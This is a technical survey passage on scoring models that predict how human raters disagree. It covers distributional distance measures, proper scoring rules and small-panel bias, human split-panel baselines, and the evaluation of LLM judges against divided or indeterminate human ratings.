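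The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, $(\hat f_k + q_k)/2$. It is symmetric and always finite. With base-2 logarithms it stays between 0 and 1, which *SHALA-LLM* (2026) cites as one of the divergence's advantages.

None of these measures uses the order of the scale. Relabelling the points at random would leave every score unchanged. Two other measures do use the order, because they compare the shares at or below each point. If $\hat C_k$ is the observed share at or below point $k$ and $Q_k$ is the predicted one, then

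$$\text{Wasserstein distance} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |\hat C_k - Q_k|, \qquad \text{ranked probability score} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (\hat C_k - Q_k)^2$$

*The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation for the scoringrules software package, describes the ranked probability score, which compares a forecast with one outcome at a time. If a whole histogram of observed ratings replaces the single outcome, the same formula gives the squared earth mover's loss.

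Clip C shows how the measures differ. Half the raters score it 1 and half score it 5. One model predicts that everyone will choose 3, and another predicts that 20% will choose each score.

| Measure | Uses the order? | All 3s | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | – | 0 | 0 |
| Manhattan | No | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Euclidean | No | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| KL, observed to predicted | No | Infinite | 0.92 |
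| Jensen–Shannon divergence, base 2 | No | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein | Yes | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Ranked probability score | Yes | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Both predictions have exactly the right mean, so both would have zero error if only the means were compared. The even spread scores better on all the other measures.

The order matters more for an item that everyone rates 5. A prediction of all 4s and a prediction of all 1s both have a Manhattan distance of 2, although the first is nearly right. Their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4, the number of points each rating would have to move.

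This advantage depends on treating the steps of the scale as equal. For the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, Leonardelli and colleagues measured each move of a rating by the difference between the two positions. As with comparisons of means, one prediction is closer than another under every spacing only if its gap $|\hat C_k - Q_k|$ is no larger at any point. The even spread meets this condition for clip C, with gaps of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, while the other prediction has a gap of 0.5 at all four points.

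Readers can also confuse measures with similar names. The total variation distance is half the Manhattan distance, and the Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the formulas in *Threading the Needle* (2025) show. So the even spread's divergence of 0.40 is a distance of 0.63.

For yes-or-no labels, the Manhattan distance is always twice the Wasserstein distance, so the two rank models in the same order. If a model predicts 50% yes and 70% of the panel said yes, the Manhattan distance is 0.4 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng et al., 2025) describes the two as "exactly equivalent", which is true of the rankings but not the scores. The factor of two probably explains why the paper's baseline for irony scores 0.26 on the training data, while the competition's own table gives 0.518 on the test data.

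### The dispute over cross-entropy

The organisers of the Learning with Disagreements competitions replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances in 2025. They cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit yes-or-no labels better. Rizzi and colleagues also warned that the measures they studied had limitations with more than two categories.

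Cross-entropy, where lower scores are better, can be misleading. A perfect prediction for an evenly split yes-or-no item scores 0.69, but a poor prediction of 60% yes when every rater says yes scores 0.51. Errors of the same size can also score differently. If 70% of a panel says yes, predictions of 50% and 90% are both 20 points off, but they score 0.69 and 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a perfect prediction.

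Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence gives every perfect prediction a score of 0, but both measures rank models in the same order on the same items.

The unequal penalties may be an advantage. A prediction of 90% leaves only 10% for "no", so someone who relied on it would see "no" three times as often as they expected. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses the KL divergence as its main measure for this kind of reason, interpreting it as the extra surprise from using the model's distribution in place of the human one. It rejects expected calibration error, a common alternative, because that takes into account only the most likely label.

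Unlike the distances, cross-entropy also measures how probable the actual ratings are under each model. If two models' cross-entropies differ by 0.05 per rating, the better model makes a set of 100 independent ratings $e^{5}$, or about 150, times as probable as the other does. Saupe and colleagues minimised cross-entropy when fitting curves to rating histograms because this finds the curve under which the ratings are most probable.

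Infinite scores are harder to defend. One rating is enough to refute a prediction that gave it 0%, but a single careless rater, or a model that rounds its output, should not decide a whole comparison. Researchers can avoid infinite scores by mixing a little of the even spread into every prediction, but the result then depends on how much they add. The all-3s prediction for clip C has a KL divergence of 5.5 with 1% of the even spread and 7.8 with 0.1%. Anyone who reports an average score should therefore state the minimum probability they used.

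Leonardelli and colleagues found the new distances intuitive and robust. They acknowledge that the largest possible Wasserstein distance differs between data sets, so the distances cannot be compared across them. They also acknowledge that the evaluation of ordered judgements needs further thought.

### Why small panels reward overconfidence

The Manhattan distance has a less obvious drawback. A measure is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score by stating it, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this property essential for evaluating forecasts. In their paper, higher scores are better. Most recent work uses the opposite convention, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and so do all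 the measures here.

Much of the theory of scoring rules comes from fields such as meteorology, where a forecaster might report a prediction they don't quite believe to improve their score. Strict propriety also matters for trained models, even though they have no such motive. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out that a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score only to the model whose distribution matches the true one.

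Suppose 70% of the population would call a post offensive, and the test data contain one randomly chosen rating. A model that correctly predicts 70% has a Manhattan distance of 0.6 if the rater says yes and 1.4 if the rater says no, which averages 0.84. A model that wrongly predicts 100% has a distance of 0 if the rater says yes and 2 if the rater says no, which averages 0.60, so it scores better on average than the correct model.

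| Predicted share of "yes" | Manhattan, one rating | Manhattan, five ratings | Squared gaps, one rating | Squared gaps, five ratings | Cross-entropy, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 0.84 | 0.346 | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.334 | 0.44 | 0.104 | 0.639 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.264 | Infinite |

The expected Manhattan distance, like the earth mover's loss in training, is lowest when the prediction equals the median share of yeses across panels. Panels of five contain four or five yeses 53% of the time, so the median, and therefore the best prediction, is 80%.

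Squaring the gap solves the problem. If $f$ is the true share of "yes", $\hat f$ the panel's share and $q$ the prediction, then

$$E\left[(\hat f - q)^2\right] = \text{Var}(\hat f) + (f-q)^2$$

The variance is the same for every model, so only the distance between the prediction and the true share affects the ranking. Cross-entropy also works, because it is a weighted sum of the observed shares, and sampling errors above and below the true shares cancel out on average.

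With five ratings, the reward for predicting 80% instead of 70% is only 0.012, which would rarely overturn a clear win. The reward is larger when the minority is small. If 90% of people would say yes, the expected Manhattan distance from a five-person panel's ratings is 0.24 for a prediction of 90% and 0.20 for a prediction of 100%. The model therefore scores best by predicting that everyone would say yes, which holds for panels of up to six. With 100 raters, the median observed share is within a percentage point of the true share, and the problem almost disappears.

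Switching to the Euclidean distance doesn't help, because for yes-or-no items it is the Manhattan distance multiplied by a constant. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, with two options, a symmetric measure can come from a proper scoring rule only if it depends on the squared gap, $(f-q)^2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric but doesn't meet this condition. If the true share is 70% and there is only one rating, the divergence is lowest on average for a prediction of about 82%. Researchers still use these measures widely. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares how people and models judge whether a statement follows from a text or a picture, reports total variation and Jensen–Shannon distances, in line with earlier work.

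One team in the 2025 competition trained its irony models to minimise the Manhattan distance because the organisers scored entries that way. This makes sense for winning the competition, but with about five raters per reply it pulls the models' predictions towards the median share across panels and away from the population's share.

### The same problem on ordered scales

The Wasserstein distance adds up the unsquared gaps between predicted and observed probabilities for four yes-or-no questions (is the rating 1, is it 2 or lower, and so on), so it has the same bias on each. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved that the prediction with the lowest expected Wasserstein distance from a sample is in general not the true distribution. They recommend squaring the gaps to get what they call the Cramér distance,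 which on a rating scale is the ranked probability score.

Take an item whose population shares follow the binomial model with a mean of 3. The table gives expected scores against panels of five.

| Predicted shares for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Wasserstein | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 25%, 38%, 25%, 6% (true) | 0.53 | 0.109 |
| 0%, 20%, 60%, 20%, 0% | 0.47 | 0.143 |

The Wasserstein distance gives a better score to a model that predicts nobody will choose 1 or 5 than to one that predicts the true shares, in which one person in eight would. The ranked probability score gives a better score to the model that predicts the true shares.

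In the extreme case of Clip C, every prediction has an expected Wasserstein distance of 2 when there is one rating per item. Half the population falls on each side of each of the four questions, so the expected gap at each question is 0.5 whatever the model predicts. The ranked probability score still separates the models, with expected scores of 1 for the true split, 1.2 for the even spread and 2 for all 3s.

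Gneiting and Raftery discuss a score, related to the Wasserstein distance, that squares how far each rating has to move instead of squaring the gaps between shares. Under that score, a forecaster always does best by putting everyone at the mean. Against a single rating of clip C, predicting all 3s would score 4 and predicting the true split would score 8 (lower is better), so the measure would push a model of the whole distribution back to predicting the average.

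Bellemare and colleagues also tested the bias by training a network to predict the year a song came out, from 1922 to 2011, as a distribution over the years. Each song has only one year, so the same difficulty arises as in a rating model with one rater per item. Minimising the Wasserstein distance gave much worse results than minimising the Cramér distance, even when the test measure was the Wasserstein distance. Minimising the KL divergence gave a slightly better likelihood than minimising the Cramér distance, but larger errors in years.

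The 2025 competition applied the Wasserstein distance to items with four to six ratings, so its scores probably favoured slightly narrow predictions. This bias is unlikely to explain the large gaps between its best and worst systems.

Researchers who use the ranked probability score don't need to build a histogram. They can score the prediction against each rating separately and average the results, which adds $\sum_k \hat C_k(1-\hat C_k)$ to the score. This amount depends only on the observed ratings, so the ranking of models stays the same.

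### Human baselines from split panels

A distance means little without something to compare it with. When Ruiz and colleagues asked a language model once for its prediction on each irony item, it scored 0.26, and so did a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every item. Averaging ten of the language model's predictions improved its score only to 0.24.

Weather forecasters turn such comparisons into a skill score, which is 0 for a simple reference forecast and 1 for a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. A score of 1, which requires a distance of zero, is also unattainable with a small panel because no model can predict the panel's sampling error.

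Some researchers therefore estimate a human baseline by splitting each panel in two and measuring the distance between the halves. *MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026) did this for 10,344 pictures. Twenty raters per picture chose whichever of eight emotions they felt, such as awe, disgust or fear. The researchers split each panel at random ten times and averaged the results. They also compared 11 AI models, now about a year old or older, with the full panels.

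| Measure | Best model | Human halves |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.097 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Correlation (higher is better) | 0.634 | 0.700 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the models come close to the human baseline but could improve on the distances. It is unclear what the Wasserstein distance means here, because the eight emotions have no natural order. The comparison with the human baseline also favours the models, because each human half contains only ten people and both halves have sampling error, while a model has no sampling error of its own and is compared with the steadier average of 20 people.

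If half the population feels awe at a picture, the shares reporting awe in two halves of a 20-person panel typically differ by about 22 percentage points. A model that predicted the true share exactly would typically miss the full panel's share by only about 11. In general, the gap between two equal halves of a panel is typically twice a perfect model's error on the full panel. A model whose error is as small as the gap between the halves can therefore still be far from perfect.

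The same correction applies to the correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.70 between halves implies a reliability of 0.82 for the full panel, so a perfect model should reach a correlation of about 0.91. Chen and colleagues also compared panels of 20 with panels of 193 and found a correlation of 0.836, which suggests a somewhat lower limit. With either limit, the best model's 0.634 is much further from the limit than from the human baseline of 0.70.

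Chen and colleagues left out human baselines for the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences because they considered such scores not comparable when the reference distribution changes. The KL divergence would also often be infinite, because one half of the raters may choose an emotion that nobody in the other half chose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, and *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports it for split panels. That study compared people's and models' labels for solidarity and anti-solidarity in speeches. The table gives the study's total variation distances.

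| Comparison | Detailed labels | Broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| One group of people and another, 10 splits | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Several models combined, and people | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 and people | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Random model and people | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The combined models look almost as close to people as people are to each other when the labels are detailed, but they are clearly further away when the labels are broad. People seem to disagree with each other mostly about the finer distinctions, while the models also differ from people about the broad category.

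*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) makes a baseline another way, by having one group of raters supply the target and a separate group compete with the model to predict it. Because models and people are scored against the same target, a researcher can describe a model by the size of the human panel that predicts as well as it does. For an evenly split item, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so a model that typically misses the population's share by 22 points predicts as well as five raters, and one that typically misses by 10 points predicts as well as 25.

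### When an average hides the divided items

Most papers report a distance averaged over all items. If people agree on most items, a model can get a good average without identifying any of the items that divide opinion. Suppose a test has 90 posts that nobody finds offensive and 10 that half of people find offensive. Model A predicts that nobody will find any post offensive. Model B correctly predicts a 50% split on the 10 divided posts, but wrongly predicts that 6% of people will find each of the others offensive. If distance is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed percentages, Model A has the better average, at 5 percentage points against 5.4 for Model B.

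| Measure, averaged over 100 posts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| Squared gaps | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| KL | Infinite | 0.056 |

The model that misses every divided post gets the lower Manhattan distance, because its few large errors add up to less than the other model's many small ones. The example uses the true shares, so small panels are not the cause. Squaring gives the large errors more weight, but if the divided posts were rare enough, any finite average could still hide the errors on them.

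One remedy is to report results separately for items with unanimous labels and items with mixed labels, as *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* does.

With small panels, however, sorting items by their observed labels creates a new distortion. Suppose 80% of people would say yes to every item in a test, and each item has five raters. About a third of the panels will be unanimous by chance. A model that correctly predicts 80% will appear to predict too low on those items, where the observed share is 100%, and too high on the rest, where it averages 70%. To avoid this, researchers can use half of each panel to sort the items and the other half to score the predictions.

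Another check is whether a model is least certain about the items people disagree on most. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* correlates the entropy of the predicted and human distributions across items. It uses this measure partly because none of its models were trained to optimise it, whereas a model trained to minimise KL divergence has an advantage when it is also evaluated on KL divergence. Entropy correlation isn't enough on its own, because a model can match the entropy exactly while predicting 70% yes when 70% of people say no.

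### Choosing a measure

The best choice of proper scoring rule depends partly on the decision at stake. For example, a website might hide any post that more than a threshold share of its users would find offensive. Following earlier work by Schervish, Gneiting and Raftery show that a proper score for a yes-or-no forecast amounts to testing the forecast at every threshold and adding up the losses from wrong decisions. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The log score, which is cross-entropy for a single rating, gives a threshold $t$ a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score is therefore better for rare but serious reactions, such as a picture that distresses one viewer in a hundred.

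Using the order of the scale gives credit for near misses, which Gneiting and Raftery consider especially desirable when predictions have several peaks. On a short rating scale, however, this credit can hide a model's failure to predict that the raters form two camps. Suppose half the population rates a clip 2 and half rates it 4. One model predicts the single-humped binomial distribution, and the other predicts both camps but puts 70% of people in the lower one.

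| Measure | Single hump | Two camps, 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Squared gaps | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| KL | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.078 | 0.080 |

The model that missed the split entirely does slightly better on the ranked probability score. That may be reasonable for a provider who wants to know how good the clip sounds to people, since the hump it predicts is within a point of most people's actual ratings. But it is a poor result for someone looking for contested items, and adding a measure that ignores the order of the rating categories would reveal the missed split.

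*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* argues that no single measure should always take precedence, because different measures suit different questions. The table lists common questions with suitable measures.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model predict the MOS? | Squared error or correlation | Can't detect disagreement |
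| Does it predict the share of unhappy users? | Squared error of that share | Ignores the rest of the distribution |
| Does it predict the whole distribution on an ordered scale? | Ranked probability score | Can miss separate camps, and treats steps as equal |
| Does it predict the shares of unordered labels? | Squared gaps (soft Brier score) | Small errors on rare labels cost little |
| Does it allow for rare ratings? | Cross-entropy or KL, with a stated minimum probability | A few confident errors can dominate |
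| How far apart are two distributions from large panels? | Wasserstein distance in scale points, or total variation as a share of raters | Rewards overconfidence if the panels are small |
| Does it know which items divide people? | Correlation between predicted and observed spread, with separate scores for divided items | Needs many raters per item |

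## Scoring AI systems and automated judges against divided raters

Distances between distributions work well for scoring a model that outputs a distribution, but many systems have to make one decision per item. A website removes a comment or leaves it up, and a program that grades chatbot answers usually returns a single verdict. Researchers can compare these decisions with each rater's label instead of a merged one. Scores then fall, sometimes steeply, but the systems' ranking changes only under certain conditions.

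### Comparing a classifier with each rater

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, wanted to know what share of people would agree with a classifier's decisions. They point out that even a model that perfectly predicts the distribution of labels will make decisions many users dislike. To avoid penalising a classifier for raters' slips, they compared each decision with people's primary labels, the label each person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

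The method starts by estimating how often people depart from their primary label. Let $p$ be that probability for a yes-or-no question. Two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is

$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

The next step removes these departures from the observed shares. If a share $f^*$ of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who actually answer "toxic" is $f = (1-p)f^* + p(1-f^*)$. Solving for $f^*$ gives

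$$f^* = \frac{f-p}{1-2p}$$

with negative results set to zero. The researchers then draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the classifier against all of them.

The paper's main example is a collection of 1.8 million online comments, each labelled by 4 to 10 raters, with about 100,000 cases in which a rater labelled the same comment again. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people who relabelled a comment contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so $p$ is about 18%. If six out of ten raters call such a comment toxic, the formula raises the toxic share from 60% to 65%. The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% to discard, which is almost the same split after the discarded labels are removed.

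Gordon and colleagues applied this to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. It would score 100% on an ordinary test.

| Task | Measure | Against all raw labels | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
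| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic example than to a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. The majority label represents people's opinions well when they judge word meanings, but poorly when they judge toxicity or credibility.

The correction for slips is the least certain part. Only the toxicity and adult content data contained repeat labels. For the other datasets, the researchers trained a model to predict each person's labels from patterns across raters and counted its errors as the raters' slips. They could try both methods on the adult content data, where the model gave a slip rate of 22.6% and the repeat labels gave 5.4%. The 62.6% figure for credibility depends entirely on the model, which is the less direct method, and on only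 50 articles.

They also checked the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, which gave a better estimate of those people's primary labels. The correction moved the accuracy 27% of the way from the uncorrected figure towards the one based on those estimates, and the ROC AUC 36% of the way, so most of the effect of the raters' inconsistency remained.

### What the lower scores mean

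The researchers also tested a real toxicity classifier, built with a popular design from a public competition.

| | Real classifier, majority labels | Real classifier, primary labels | Perfect majority predictor, primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "toxic" predictions that match the labels, and recall is the share of comments labelled toxic that the classifier flags. A reader who saw only the first column would think the classifier ranked comments almost perfectly.

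The perfect majority predictor has the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve, because no single answer can agree with more people than the majority answer does. Gordon and colleagues describe its scores on the other measures as upper limits too, but a classifier can exceed those. One that calls everything toxic has a recall of 1, and the real classifier's recall is already slightly above the perfect majority predictor's.

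ROC AUC also has a higher limit, because a classifier can output a graded score. Suppose 40% of people find each of 100 comments toxic, and nobody finds any of another 100 toxic. The majority label is "not toxic" for all 200, so the majority predictor can't rank them and scores 0.5. A model that outputs the true shares scores 0.81. The drop from 1 to 0.734 therefore comes from both people's disagreement and the reduction of their opinions to yes or no.

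Small panels have the opposite effect and inflate the accuracy limit. If a yes-or-no question divides the population evenly, any panel of three raters will still have a majority of at least two-thirds. The majority predictor then seems to agree with 75% of people on average, when it actually agrees with 50%. The adult content data include pages with only three labels, so even 79.5% may be too high.

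### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Larger panels avoid that problem, and *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides them, with more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters were demographically balanced and answered questions about five areas of safety, including bias and misinformation.

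There are far fewer opinions than ratings. In the smaller part of the collection, the 123 people mentioned earlier gave 731,850 ratings of 350 conversations. That is 17 answers per person per conversation, so the ratings come from about 43,000 separate readings.

If 60 raters in a panel of 123 call one conversation unsafe and 6 call another unsafe, the majority label for both is "safe", which hides the difference between them. With 123 raters, the share who call a conversation unsafe has a standard error of at most 4.5 percentage points, so 49% is easily distinguished from 5%. But a result of 49% doesn't establish whether just under or just over half of the population would call the conversation unsafe, and the majority label depends on that.

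The later resampling study by Pandita, Welty and colleagues found that, on DICES, comparing label shares could separate two simulated models with far fewer ratings than comparing accuracy on the most common label. This is strong evidence for keeping the shares when the systems being compared also produce shares. It doesn't show that the two methods would rank real chatbots differently, because the simulation was designed to make one model better than the other.

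*DICES Dataset* acknowledges that it has few conversations and that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and faulty items. Any of these four could cause a low score against individual raters.

The score also depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, reports a survey of 17,280 people in which young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A classifier with one threshold for everyone will therefore disagree with some groups more than others, even if its overall score is as high as possible.

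Gordon and colleagues later developed "jury learning", which lets a moderator choose the mix of people whose predicted labels decide the outcome. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of raters, and 14% of toxicity decisions changed.

### When one person would accept two answers

Gordon and colleagues acknowledged a further weakness of primary labels. Someone whose usual answer is "toxic" might also accept "not toxic", but a classifier that answers "not toxic" gets no credit. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in language-model judges, which rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater finds more than one rating reasonable, perhaps because the instructions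 are vague or some context is missing.

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which a rater picks one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option they find reasonable. The invented figures below show how the choice between these formats can change which judge scores best.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Says "toxic" if forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" |
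|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

People who would accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as a reasonable answer pick "toxic" half the time when forced to choose. Judge A accepts the same answers as people do, but always picks "not toxic" when it accepts both. Judge B never accepts both. B looks perfect and A looks poor when they are scored on forced choices. But if a website hides comments that at least half of people would accept as toxic, only A makes the right decision.

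Given these figures, leaving the comment up should also score differently, because it contradicts 40% of the forced choices but only 10% of people think "not toxic" is unreasonable.

More raters would not solve the problem, because many combinations of response sets produce the same forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the instructions tell raters what to choose in every doubtful case, for example with a "maybe" option that they must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets directly, by asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable. For each option, the evaluator then compares the share of raters who accept it with the share of the judge's responses that include it, and squares the difference.

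### How much the choice of judge suffers

To measure the loss, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models, all now superseded, on 11 rating tasks such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model about each item ten times in both formats. They then picked the judge that agreed best with people under each of several measures, and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter and estimated how common a property is.

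In the toxicity task, Mistral Small made the filtering decisions most consistent with people's, but it ranked seventh out of eight judges on agreement with forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices but was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching people's filtering decisions. The published version by Guerdan and colleagues covers nine models and reports a largest loss of 31%.

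In another task, rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on KL divergence measured from the judge's shares to people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error.

An important limitation of these results is that the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to construct the response sets. They assumed that some fraction of the people who gave the negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for different fractions. The table above uses a fraction of one half. They took the range of fractions from the models, whose values for the fluency task ran from about 0.1 to 0.53. They also used the same fraction for every item in a task, although people are probably less flexible about an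 obvious slur than about a sarcastic remark.

The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead if people resemble the models in this respect, but not how often people find two answers reasonable. Testing the remedy would take little data, because 100 ratings collected in both formats were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete knowledge of the response sets.

### A judge's uncertainty and people's disagreement

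Another question is what the spread of a judge's answers represents, such as the spread across each model's ten answers. An evaluator can measure the spread by reading the probabilities that a language model gives to each score from 1 to 5, or by running the model many times and counting its answers.

Suppose an automated judge gives one answer a 45% chance of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 15% of a 5, and another answer a 45% chance of a 3, 40% of a 2 and 15% of a 1. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the means are 3.7 and 2.3. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean score predicted people's preferences better than the most likely score in every setting they tested. They also found that the distribution narrows when a judge writes out its reasoning first, probably because the final score mostly follows from that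 reasoning.

The mean is a better score, but the distribution behind it may not match the distribution of human ratings. Its width depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a judge labels a comment "toxic" with 60% probability at the standard temperature, that probability becomes 69% at half the temperature, 55% at double, and 100% at zero, even though people's opinions of the comment haven't changed.

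Ten runs of one automated judge are more like one person rating an item ten times than like ten people rating it once. In the additive rater model, the variation between runs belongs with the random error, not with the differences between raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary in the worst cases. An evaluator who took this variation for human disagreement could mark an item as divisive when the judge was only inconsistent. The evaluator could just as easily assume that people agree about a post because the judge gives it the same score every time, when people are in fact evenly divided.

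### Asking a judge for shares

A model can also directly output the percentage of people it predicts would choose each rating. Ruiz and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on the four collections in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition. They generated ten predictions for each item and either averaged them or chose one by a method called best-of-N. In best-of-N, a second run of a language model graded the reasoning behind each prediction step by step, and the prediction with the best grade was kept. A lower distance means that the predicted distribution is closer to the distribution of people's ratings.

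| Prediction | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares for every item | 1.14 | 2.89 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| One prediction from the model | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Best reasoning out of ten | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Closest of the ten to the human ratings | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Averaging the predictions improved the results on all four collections, by around 10%. This was partly guaranteed, because under the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances an averaged prediction can never be farther from the human histogram than the separate predictions are on average, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

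Best-of-N made almost no difference to predictions of disagreement, although it raised the rate of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems by 14% and 18%. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the model reasons more vaguely about disagreement than about mathematics, and they found that it writes about ten times as much on hard mathematics problems. They attribute both differences to training that rewards mathematics, code and logic. Another likely reason is that good reasoning about disagreement doesn't determine the exact split. A model can describe two sensible readings of a post and then guess 70–30 when the true split is 50–50.

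The last row of the table shows how much better a perfect selector could do. No real selector could match it, because the perfect selector chooses after seeing the human ratings and so also benefits from predictions that happen to match the chance variation in a small panel.

Ruiz and colleagues distinguish the spread within a predicted distribution, which is the model's estimate of how much people disagree, from the variation between the ten predictions. This variation was larger on items where the predictions were further from the human ratings, so it is a useful warning that the model may be wrong.

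On the competition's test data, the averaged predictions ranked fifth out of 15. On each collection, they closed 54% to 66% of the gap between the simple baseline and the best system. That is a respectable result for a model not trained on these data, but the systems that learned from past ratings were clearly better.

### Simulating individual raters

The same team also tried having a model answer as each rater and then counting the answers, but this did worse. On irony, Qwen3-32B got a person's label wrong 41% of the time, compared with 32% for always giving the most frequent answer.

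*XPASS-VIS* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ratings of beauty. Its 129 raters each scored about 650 artworks, fashion photographs and landscapes from 1 to 7. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash received each picture with details about the rater, such as age, gender, nationality, personality and interest in art, and predicted that person's score. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, averaged across raters.

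| Model | Information about the rater | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Personal details | 0.275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Personal details | 0.248 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Personal details | 0.238 |
| NIMA, trained on other people's ratings | None | 0.424 |
| Best personalised model | Personal details and 100 of the person's ratings | 0.470 |

NIMA, the image model described earlier, gives a picture the same score for every rater, but it still predicted individual people's ratings much better than the language models did. Most of what the best model could predict about a person's ratings was therefore shared taste, and personalisation added only 0.046.

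The consistency of people's own ratings gives some idea of how well a model could predict them. When raters saw some pictures twice, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. If the errors on the two occasions were independent, a model that predicted each rater's lasting opinions exactly would correlate with their scores on either occasion at about 0.76, far above what the best model achieved.

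Hayashi and colleagues gave the language models no examples of anyone's ratings and did not tune the prompts, so the comparison favours the trained models. The result also fits Sorensen and Choi's earlier finding that past labels help much more than demographics. But a simulated panel could get the overall split right while assigning the wrong opinion to each person, and these correlations don't test whether the split is right.

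### Yes-or-no verdicts and 100-point scales

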